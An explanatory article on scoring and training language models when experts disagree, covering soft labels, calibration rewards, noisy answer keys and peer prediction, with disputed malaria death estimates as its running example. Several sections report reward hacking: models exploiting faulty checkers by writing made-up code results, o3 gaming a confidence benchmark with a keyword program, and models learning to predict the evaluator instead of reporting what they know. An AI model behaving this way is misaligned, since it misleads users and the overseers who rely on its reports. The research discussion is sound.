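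In one case, six dermatologists looked at the same dark spot. Two ranked hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) first. One named only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One listed hemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag as equally likely. The other two ranked different conditions first, and one of them mentioned neither hemangioma nor melanoma.

Earlier evaluations turned such lists into one answer. They gave each condition one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third and so on, added up the points and used the winner as the key. Stutz and colleagues replaced this with a statistical model that works in three steps:

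1. It treats the lists as evidence about how likely each condition is, given the photograph.
2. It draws 1,000 sets of probabilities that are all consistent with the lists.
3. It marks the AI system against the top condition in each set and averages the results.

The share of sets with the same top condition shows how certain the key is. A simple version of the method, applied to the ten-expert example, gives a 73% chance that "yes" is the majority view in the profession. With 100 experts split 60 to 40, the chance rises to about 98%. Asking more experts makes it clearer which side is ahead, but four in ten still disagree. Stutz and colleagues call doubt about which side is ahead "annotation uncertainty" and the doubt that remains among the experts "inherent uncertainty". A blurred photograph would leave some inherent uncertainty however many doctors looked at it.

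For the dark spot, two AI systems each named three possible conditions. Both included hemangioma, but only the second included melanoma. If the key were just "hemangioma", both systems would be marked right. The first system's list included the top condition in 70% of the 1,000 sampled keys, and the second's included it in all of them. This difference is useful to measure because the first system left out a possible cancer.

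The top condition was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. An AI system's accuracy across the whole test varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sampled keys. The older single-answer keys typically overstated accuracy. Accuracy fell much further when a system had to name the doctors' top two or three conditions exactly, which also changed the ranking of the four systems. A developer's choice between them could therefore depend on how the evaluator handled the doctors' second and third candidates.

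The method has a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists, and a higher value makes the sampled answer keys more alike. Stutz and colleagues had no good way to choose the value, so they reported results for a range. They also tried two statistical models. Both identified mostly the same cases as uncertain, but switching to the second lowered the first system's score for the dark spot from 70% to 52%. Soft labels made this way depend on modelling choices, as estimates of malaria deaths do. Both models also assume that dermatologists err independently, so neither accounts for a mistake that most of them would make.

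### Why strong and weak performers look alike on disputed cases

Grading against the majority answer also makes it harder to tell a good model from a poor one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a biased coin in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. If 60% of doctors would give the majority's diagnosis, a similar doctor has an expected accuracy of 60% on such cases, while someone guessing yes or no at random has an expected accuracy of 50%. The chance that the doctor matches the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of doctors would agree, the chance is 99%.

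Elangovan and colleagues checked the prediction on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Five radiologists had independently marked each X-ray for a list of findings, and their majority view became the answer key. Three other radiologists had also read the X-rays, which gave a fair human comparison. The researchers tested several AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. The table shows accuracy at spotting medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

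| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists scored 26 points higher than both models on the unanimous cases, but only 5 to 7 points higher on the closest votes. The gap narrowed because the radiologists disagreed more with each other, and therefore with the key, not because the models were better at reading difficult X-rays. A test made up mostly of 3-to-2 cases would make the models look nearly as good as doctors.

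The paper's other prominent example is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 2 points below the radiologists' overall but 35 points below on unanimous cases. Only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for much of the gap. The gap in plain accuracy was 7 points.

Differences between models are also harder to see on disputed cases. Gemini 3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 on unanimous cases but slightly lower on cases with a 3-to-2 vote. The gap between models also narrowed in a larger set of sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI, where four language models scored between 69% and 89% on 5,759 unanimous pairs but between 50% and 61% on 1,599 pairs with a 3-to-2 vote.

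Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is better than removing disputed cases, as many factuality benchmarks do, because readers can still see how a model behaves when experts disagree.

They also argue that soft labels have the same problem, but their proof covers only scores against the majority answer. They are partly right. When experts split 60 to 40, the Brier penalty averaged over them is 0.24 for a model that states 60% and 0.25 for one that states 50% because it has no information, so the score barely distinguishes the two. But a model that states 95% has a penalty of 0.36, so soft labels still expose overconfidence on disputed cases. Across a whole test, they also reward a model for identifying which cases are disputed, because stating 50% on a unanimous case adds an avoidable penalty.

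### Experts' stated confidence in climate reports

Polling experts on every question is expensive, but some expert bodies already publish how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, labels many of its findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. It chooses the level by weighing the amount and quality of the evidence and how much specialists agree.

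*CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 findings from three IPCC reports, hid the confidence level assigned to each, and asked language models to supply it. In June 2023, GPT-4 chose the right level for 44.3% of 300 test statements, or 47.0% when the prompt included four solved examples. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three people without climate expertise were right about 36% of the time.

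The models rated low- and medium-confidence findings too high, which Lacombe and colleagues describe as overconfidence. For GPT-4, this was mostly a failure to tell the levels apart. With the solved examples, its average rating over the whole test was only 0.08 of a level too high, so it must also have rated many of the best-established findings too low. Its rating rose by only about a third of a level for each step on the IPCC's scale. Cohere's Command-XL was overconfident, though, with ratings averaging about 0.7 of a level too high.

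GPT-3.5 was about twice as good at distinguishing levels in the 2021 report, which came out before its training data ended, as in the two 2022 reports. It may have memorized parts of the 2021 report. But the 2022 reports cover different subjects, such as the effects of climate change on societies, which may be harder to judge.

Newer models did little better at first. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the leading models, got 48.7%. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, got 53.7% after training on the other 7,794 labelled statements. When asked to label all 300 statements at once, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that picked labels based on certain words, for example "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The program used no knowledge of the climate but got 40.7%, more than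 the three human non-experts, so some of the score on this test comes from recognising how IPCC authors write.

The study's main claim is that longer reasoning makes models worse at judging expert confidence. It tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different limits on how many tokens (pieces of words) it could use to think. Accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small amount, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance, and the fall is not strong evidence either. In a second test, the model had to reproduce an international agency's ratings of how likely 1,053 substances and exposures are to cause cancer. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% with reasoning, which is stronger evidence. These results may not hold for current models.

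Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to access to evidence, but the model may have just looked up the labels, since the IPCC's reports are online and print the confidence level in brackets after each finding. Looking up the label would be a good way to answer a question about the IPCC's views, but a score earned that way would reveal little about whether the model can judge evidence for itself.

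*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 fairly small open models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report with similar confidence levels. Its ranked probability score, a version of the continuous ranked probability score for a few ordered levels, accounts for how far each answer is from the experts' level. If the experts chose "high", a model that is certain of "medium" gets a penalty of 1, and a model certain of "low" gets a penalty of 2.

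In some runs, the prompt included a user's claim that several researchers thought the evidence was much weaker, or much stronger, than the assessment's authors did. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3%. Under the same pressure, its accuracy was 38.1% when the prompt also included the assessment's summary of the evidence, and 58.6% when it added the authors' explanation of their confidence as well. Partial information made some models less accurate. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy under pressure fell from 26.9% to 11.7% when the prompt described the evidence and the gaps in it, then rose to 47.3% when the prompt added the authors' explanation.

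The scores without pressure are less impressive than they look. The assessment's authors rated 415 of the 770 claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would get 53.9%, slightly more than Mistral-7B got. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, got 54.2% both with and without pressure, so it probably gave the same answer to nearly every claim. An evaluator who looked only at the effect of pressure could wrongly conclude that the model resists it.

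### When the division of opinion can stand in for the truth

All these tests measure how well a model knows what experts think, including how divided or unsure they are, which is sometimes what the evaluator wants to know. If a user asks how many specialists accept a claim, the experts' vote is the correct answer. The vote is also nearly the correct answer for the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, because what a sentence implies depends largely on how people understand it.

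A skin condition is different, because the patient either has melanoma or doesn't, whatever the dermatologists think. The share of experts who accept a claim isn't the same as the probability that it is true, even when the experts are good. If ten experts each think a claim is 60% likely and have to vote yes or no, all ten will vote yes, and the soft label will be 100%. The soft label can also be too low. Suppose ten experts judge independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the claim had a 50% chance of being true before they voted. If they split 6 to 4 in favour, the claim is 94% likely to be true, because each of the two extra votes multiplies the odds by four. A model that correctly gave 94% would be penalised for not matching the soft label of 60%.

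Asking experts for probabilities instead of votes avoids the first of these problems. The evaluator still needs evidence that the experts' probabilities are reliable, such as biopsy results for earlier scans. The IPCC's confidence levels can't be checked this way, because they aren't probabilities and have no expected success rate. Lacombe and colleagues also note that the levels change as evidence accumulates, so a model that anticipated a revision would be marked wrong until the next report.

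Soft labels are a reasonable substitute for the truth when experts have often been tested against outcomes on similar questions, and when they have evidence that the model lacks. They are much less reliable when the experts learned from the same sources, because the experts may then share a mistake, and their agreement will look like certainty. For example, malaria specialists used to believe that few people die of the disease after childhood, and polling them might have produced a soft label close to 100%. The Sierra Leone survey gives reason to doubt that belief, but a model that assigned it a much lower probability would have scored badly, and training on that score would have moved the model toward the specialists' view.

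## Training experiments and what each score rewards

When a developer trains a model on an answer key, a disputed figure in the key changes the model's later answers as well as its score. Researchers have trained models to state calibrated confidence and measured how much damage faulty keys do. None of these experiments used figures that experts dispute, so any conclusions about malaria deaths have to be inferred from the reward formulas and from results on mathematics, code and quiz questions.

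### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

To support their comparison with a student's exam, Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best-scoring response when only right answers earn credit. The grader accepts at least one of a finite number of plausible answers, so at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

The proof treats the model's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible graders. For a disputed figure, this distribution represents the model's uncertainty about which agency's report the grader copied.

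Evaluators can discourage guessing by penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in the question itself. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When only accuracy counted, this check lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, for example. When the stated rule was equivalent to losing one point per error, the check raised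 every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Neither remedy would help much with a disputed figure. A model that gave 655,000 both times would pass the consistency check. A model that assigned a 90% probability to WHO's figure being in the answer key would also meet a 75% confidence threshold, even if it rated IHME's estimate as more plausible.

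### How RLCR rewards stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a reward that depends on the model's confidence as well as its answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For each training question:

1. The model reasons about the question and gives an answer, y.
2. It writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1.
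3. A program compares y with the answer key.
4. The model earns the reward 1[match] − (q − 1[match])², where 1[match] is 1 if y matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

The squared term is the Brier score. A matching answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has a chance p of matching the key, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

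The last term penalizes any gap between q and p, so the model does best by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to match.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier score with the log score in the combined reward would bring back a version of this problem. A surely wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of matching would earn −0.19 on average. The wrong answer would earn more on average whenever the model's best guess had less than about a 65% chance of matching.

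*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on models trained to please users, outlines a penalty based on the unsquared gap between confidence and correctness. This penalty is improper, meaning that a model can score better by reporting more certainty than it has. For questions without known answers, the paper suggests replacing correctness with agreement among a model's own answers or among several models. Agreement would be a poor substitute on malaria if the models had all read WHO's reports, because they could agree by repeating the same estimates.

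### What RLCR achieved in experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, in two separate experiments. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information. The second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. After each experiment, they also tested the model on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on.

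| Training questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other kinds of questions | Calibration error on other kinds of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
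| Mathematics: right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with that accuracy would have the same calibration error if it claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

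Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the right-or-wrong model to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, but that was still far lower than the right-or-wrong model's error.

A rival method trains a second model to judge the first one's answers. Its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other questions, close to RLCR's, but it requires running two models. On mathematics, the second model was better than RLCR at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

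The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar kinds of questions, where the error was still 0.21. The RLCR model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

A later test found a larger drop in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with both rewards. Compared with right-or-wrong training, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It improved calibration for all three, though only from 0.35 to 0.29 for Llama. Lee and Lee were promoting their own method, which also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning and recovered part of the lost accuracy. Still, their results are a warning that a real training run may not reach the best-scoring behaviour that the proof identifies.

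### Several answers with probabilities

Under RLCR, a model gives one answer, which is awkward when two are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model can list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of listed answers that match the key, minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences must add up to no more than 100%. In one of the paper's medical examples, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

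Qwen3-8B was trained to give three diagnoses per case on 25,000 medical cases in which more than one diagnosis could be acceptable. Its score for correct diagnoses per case was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a model trained with ordinary RLCR that answered each case three separate times, and it used less than half as many tokens. However, its first answer was right less often (43% compared with 55%). The first answer was right slightly more often on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs (19% compared with 17%) and more often on programming tasks (48% compared with 27%).

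The drop on medical cases matters for anyone who reads only the first line of an answer. For malaria deaths, though, the longer format is attractive because a model can give both estimates and its probability for each.

### A calibration reward on a disputed figure

Suppose agencies A and B publish different figures, and the evidence gives A's figure a 40% chance of being right and B's a 60% chance. For simplicity, assume one of the two is right. An honest model would answer B with 60% confidence. The table shows the reward RLCR would give for different answers.

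| Answer and confidence | Key always uses A | Key always uses B | Key picks an agency at random (average) | Someone knows the truth (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| A, 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A, 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| B, 50% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B, 60% | −0.36 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| B, 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

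If the key always uses A, the honest answer scores −0.36, while claiming to be certain of A scores 1. Choosing A with 40% confidence would score only 0.64. The same reward formula produced good calibration on HotpotQA. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the chance of matching the key, which is 100% for A's figure and 0% for B's. A calibration reward therefore trains the model to be calibrated to the key, just as a biased reference value shifts the best-scoring forecast towards its bias.

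Most experiments in this area train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a model produces four answers: A at 100%, A at 40%, B at 60% and B at 100%. If the answer key lists A, the average reward is 0.07, so training makes both A answers more likely and both B answers less likely. Once the B answers have become rare, the comparison is mainly between A at 100% and A at 40%, so the 40% answer falls below average and training removes it too.

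With a random key, each figure matches half the time, so the best answer is either figure at 50%. The model would learn to report 50% whether the evidence favoured B by 60 to 40 or by 95 to 5. In the first case, honestly reporting B at 60% would lower the average score by only 0.01 per question, so the pressure to report 50% would be weak and might be hard to detect in a noisy training run. In the second, reporting B at 95% would lower the average score from 0.25 to 0.05.

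The evaluator would also have to pick the agency afresh each time the question came up. If a question kept the same pick whenever training repeated it, the model could memorise the picks. It would then express certainty in A on some questions and in B on others, regardless of the evidence.

Letting the model give several answers reduces the damage but doesn't remove the bias. A model that listed A at 40% and B at 60% would earn 0.64 if the answer key used A's figure, instead of the −0.36 it would earn for answering B alone. But listing A at 100% and B at 0% would earn 1, so training on A's figures would still gradually make the model less uncertain.

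Some developers reward numerical answers for closeness instead of an exact match. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) describes two such rewards, one that falls in a straight line with distance from the reference number and one that follows a bell curve. If the answer key held WHO's malaria figure of 655,000, both would draw answers towards it, since 800,000 would earn more than 900,000. If the key were instead chosen at random between WHO's figure and IHME's 1.24 million, the straight-line reward would have the same average for every answer from one figure to the other, because moving closer to one means moving equally far from the other. A wide bell curve would favour the midpoint, while a narrow one would favour either agency's figure.

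### Random errors in the answer key

Researchers disagree about how well training tolerates faulty answer keys, partly because they use "noise" for two different things. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the model's answer is correct, as when a checker accidentally flips one verdict in ten. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on something in the answer, so that a model can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

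*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about training with a checker that makes random errors. In its theory, the result depends on one number, J, which is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Right answers then earn 0.5 more than wrong ones on average, so training still favours them, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs with different amounts of artificial noise, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the theory predicted.

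The theory also predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but real training runs stop before then. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the Python model reached 20.8% with clean rewards but only 14.6% to 16.0% when J was 0.3. The 14.6% result came from a checker that erred mostly by accepting wrong programs.

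Other models and training set-ups gave very different results. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions and still got a Qwen model to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Qwen family, which was used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model.

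### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute an optimistic earlier report that a model trained on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on right answers. They rechecked the "wrong" answers and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid solutions, and the original checker didn't recognise some equivalent ways of writing a number.

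The researchers removed those problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of competition problems than the same model trained on right answers. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Methods designed to correct for noise hardly helped, including one that the researchers gave the true error rate.

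The wrong answers were ones the model had produced before training, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward with this key was about two and a half times its average with the correct key. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, because training strengthened mistakes the model already tended to make. A key full of WHO's figures could have a similar effect if those figures appear more often in models' training data than rival estimates do, though none of these studies tested this.

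Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They found faults in the answers to 372 of 600 questions from a set that asks models to turn ordinary English into database queries. Models trained on the original answers scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Human errors resemble a bad death estimate more than random flips do, because the same question gets the same wrong answer every time.

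Gupta and Joshi conclude that separating the kinds of error resolves most of the disagreement. Random flips mostly slow learning down, while fixed wrong answers gradually reduce accuracy as they become more common. That seems a fair reading of these two sets of experiments, but it doesn't explain why random flips made a Llama model collapse and not a Qwen model.

A wrong agency figure is a fixed error, because the checker rejects the true number every time that question is asked. J for that question therefore can't be positive, even if the key is right about everything else and the average J is high. Zhu and Kang's result for 10% wrong answers suggests that a developer might see a loss of only a point or two overall. Meanwhile, the model could have learned to state the wrong figure confidently on every disputed question, especially if those questions were easy to recognise, for example because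 they all concerned deaths in countries without registers.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added faults to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which improved from about 20% correct to 90% when the checker had no faults.

When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. In one run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model began writing pieces of code followed by made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

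In these experiments, the checker most like a biased agency accepted numbers close to the right answer. When it accepted errors in both directions, accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because by about step 50 nearly every answer earned the reward, leaving the model nothing more to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

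Grading against an agency whose figures always run low would also push answers in one direction. The comparison with the one-sided checker is loose, because that checker still accepted the exact right answer. A key holding only the agency's figure would reject it, which makes the key worse in this respect.

Most of the stalled runs recovered with a perfect checker at one step in every ten, but runs whose accuracy had collapsed needed it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the faulty checker and combined it with correct arithmetic. Questions with known answers might help in the same way when training on disputed figures, but a model could still keep its habit of quoting WHO.

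### Learning to predict the evaluator

If the answer key consists of WHO's figures, a model that estimates deaths from the evidence and a model that predicts what WHO published give the same answers where WHO is right, but only the model that predicts WHO's figures earns the reward where WHO is wrong.

Researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center described a general version of this problem in 2021. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned about the world. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault that people check by camera. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the AI could report what it knows, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies give the same answers as long as the camera shows the truth, so training on such cases can't favour one over the other. If a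 thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the AI that predicts human beliefs will say the diamond is still there.

The malaria key is worse than the camera in one way, because the training data can favour the predictor outright. But it is easier to see how often a model repeats the key, because WHO's reports are public and anyone can compare the model's answers with them.

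Kalai and colleagues' mathematical account of guessing fits this worry closely because it represents a model's uncertainty as beliefs about the grader. That representation is convenient for a proof, but it isn't evidence that models reason explicitly about who is marking them. A model could learn to favour WHO's figures without representing the evaluator at all, and the effect on someone asking about malaria would be the same.

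These experiments also don't show whether a model trained this way would lose its own estimate or only stop reporting it, because none of them tested for a hidden estimate that differed from the rewarded answer. Qwen kept its skill at arithmetic while learning to answer in Chinese, so training on an odd checker doesn't have to destroy what a model knows.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by naming the source in the question. "How many malaria deaths in 2010 did WHO estimate in its 2011 report?" has a correct answer, 655,000, and a model that predicts WHO's figure is doing what the user asked. Grading is harder when the user asks only how many people died.

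### The incentives of five answer keys

An evaluator has five main ways to treat a disputed question, excluding peer prediction, which scores answers against other people's or models' answers. The table applies these five to the example in which the evidence favours B by 60 to 40. The first three rows use the RLCR reward with one answer, and the last column is inferred from the formulas.

| Answer key | Best-scoring answer | What training would teach |
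| --- | --- | --- |
| One agency, A | A, 100% | To repeat that agency's figures with certainty |
| Any agency | A or B, 100% | To state one published figure and leave out the dispute |
| Pooled distribution, 40% A and 60% B | B, 60% | To report the evaluator's weights |
| Disputed questions dropped | None, because there is no reward | Whatever carries over from settled questions |
| Fixed reward for hedging | A hedge, unless a guess is likely enough to match | To hedge whenever that pays better than guessing |

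Accepting any agency's figure would make 100% confidence mean only that the figure appears on a list, but a user would read it as certainty about the number of deaths. The honest answer, B at 60%, would earn 0.84, while claiming certainty would earn the full point. The format with several answers would help here, because the model would earn a point for each published figure it named.

A pooled distribution is the only one of the first three keys that rewards stated doubt, and developers already have tools for training on one. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to divide its probability among eight ranges of speed for a computer program, then scored its forecast against the measured speed. One of its rewards penalised probability placed far from the measurement more than probability nearby. For malaria, an evaluator could split the possible numbers of deaths into ranges and average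 the same kind of reward over the pooled distribution.

A model with better evidence than the pool would still score lower by using it. If it had good reason to think B 90% likely but the pool gave B 60%, answering B at 90% would score 0.27 on average, compared with 0.36 for repeating the pool's 60%. With equal weights, the model would learn to answer 50%, as it does when an agency is chosen at random.

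Dropping disputed questions avoids rewarding a wrong figure, but the model then gets no training on how to answer them. Better calibration learned on other questions may carry over. In the RLCR experiments, RLCR training on HotpotQA produced less than half as much calibration error on other kinds of questions as right-or-wrong training did. Those questions also had accepted answers, however, so the improvement might not extend to questions on which experts disagree.

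The effect of a reward for hedging depends heavily on its size. If a hedge earns 0.5 and an answer that matches the key earns 1, a model with a 60% chance of matching should guess. Raising the reward to 0.75 makes hedging the better choice. It also makes hedging better on any settled question where the model is less than 75% sure, though many users would prefer a good guess there. A model that knows the evaluator uses WHO's figures is almost certain to match the key, so it would still answer 655,000 without mentioning any doubt.

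The evaluator could instead reward hedging only on questions already marked as disputed. This would teach a model to recognise the kinds of questions on which experts disagree, which is useful. But "experts disagree", with no further detail, would get the same reward whether the evidence was split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5. To teach a model to distinguish these cases, the evaluator would have to score the model's probabilities or ranges, and it would again need something to score them against.

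## Experiments on scoring without an answer key

Unlike the rewards in the training experiments, peer prediction doesn't need an answer key. It scores an answer by how well that answer helps predict what other people or models will say. The hope is that people who have each looked into malaria deaths will have noticed some of the same facts, so an honest answer from one helps predict the others' answers.

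### Two analysts and one question

Suppose two analysts, Alice and Bob, each say whether malaria killed more than a million people in 2010. Both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that it did. Each then studies separate evidence, which points to the correct answer 80% of the time.

The simplest scheme pays Alice if her answer matches Bob's. If her evidence points to "yes", she still sees a 62% chance that Bob will say "no", because "yes" was unlikely to begin with. She expects to earn more by saying "no", so the evaluator never learns what her evidence showed.

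Peer prediction fixes this by scoring a forecast of Bob's answer. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) traces the method to Miller and colleagues. The evaluator first works out how likely Bob is to say "yes", which is 38% if Alice's evidence points to "yes" and 22% if it points to "no". Alice's answer then selects one of these two forecasts, and a proper scoring rule compares it with what Bob says. When her evidence points to "yes", her expected Brier penalty is 0.237 if she says "yes" and 0.265 if she says "no". Alice therefore does best by being honest if Bob is, and vice versa. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

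There are other equilibria. If both analysts always say "no" without looking at the evidence, each gets a penalty of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 for honest work. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that participants in one online experiment did coordinate on the best-paid reports. The evaluator also has to know the 38% and 22% in advance, which requires knowing how good the analysts' evidence is.

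Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) studied a scheme that uses many questions to remove the reward for lazy agreement. It rewards two analysts for matching on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers match across different questions. Two analysts who always say "no" match every time in both comparisons, so they score zero. If all the questions are like the malaria one, honest analysts match 68% of the time on the same question and 61.5% on different ones, so they score 0.065 on average.

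Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a weakness in such schemes: students who grade each other's essays can agree by looking at length or grammar, without reading the argument. Analysts of death estimates could agree even more easily by copying WHO's reports. Suppose WHO's figures imply "yes" on 26% of the questions, the same share as the analysts' own evidence. Two analysts who copy WHO always match on the same question and match 61.5% of the time on different ones, so each earns 0.385, about six times the reward for honest work.

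Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A scheme that relies only on the reports, without information about how the evidence is distributed, can't guarantee that the best-paid equilibrium is the one where people honestly report evidence that takes effort to gather. They recommend checking some answers against a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest, which needs fewer trusted checks than combining the checks with peer prediction. This works for essays because a teaching assistant can grade any of them, but no evaluator can check an estimate of malaria deaths in 2010 in the same way.

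### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets around the need to know the 38% and 22% by asking the respondents. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose each option. An answer earns

log(actual share / average predicted share)

so it does well if it is more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of specialists say "yes" but the average prediction was 20%, "yes" earns 0.41 and "no" earns −0.13. (The formula uses a geometric average.)

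Analysts score best by answering honestly because people treat their own view as a clue to other people's. In a large group of analysts like Alice and Bob, those with evidence for "yes" expect 38% of the group to say "yes", but know that those with evidence for "no" predict only 22%. The average prediction should therefore be below 38%, which makes "yes" their best answer. The same reasoning leads the other analysts to say "no".

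A well-informed minority can win under this rule. Specialists who know IHME's work also know that many colleagues will quote WHO, while colleagues who have read only WHO may not realise how many people disagree. But a wrong answer can also be surprisingly common, because believers in an eccentric theory know that most people reject it, while outsiders may underestimate how many believers there are.

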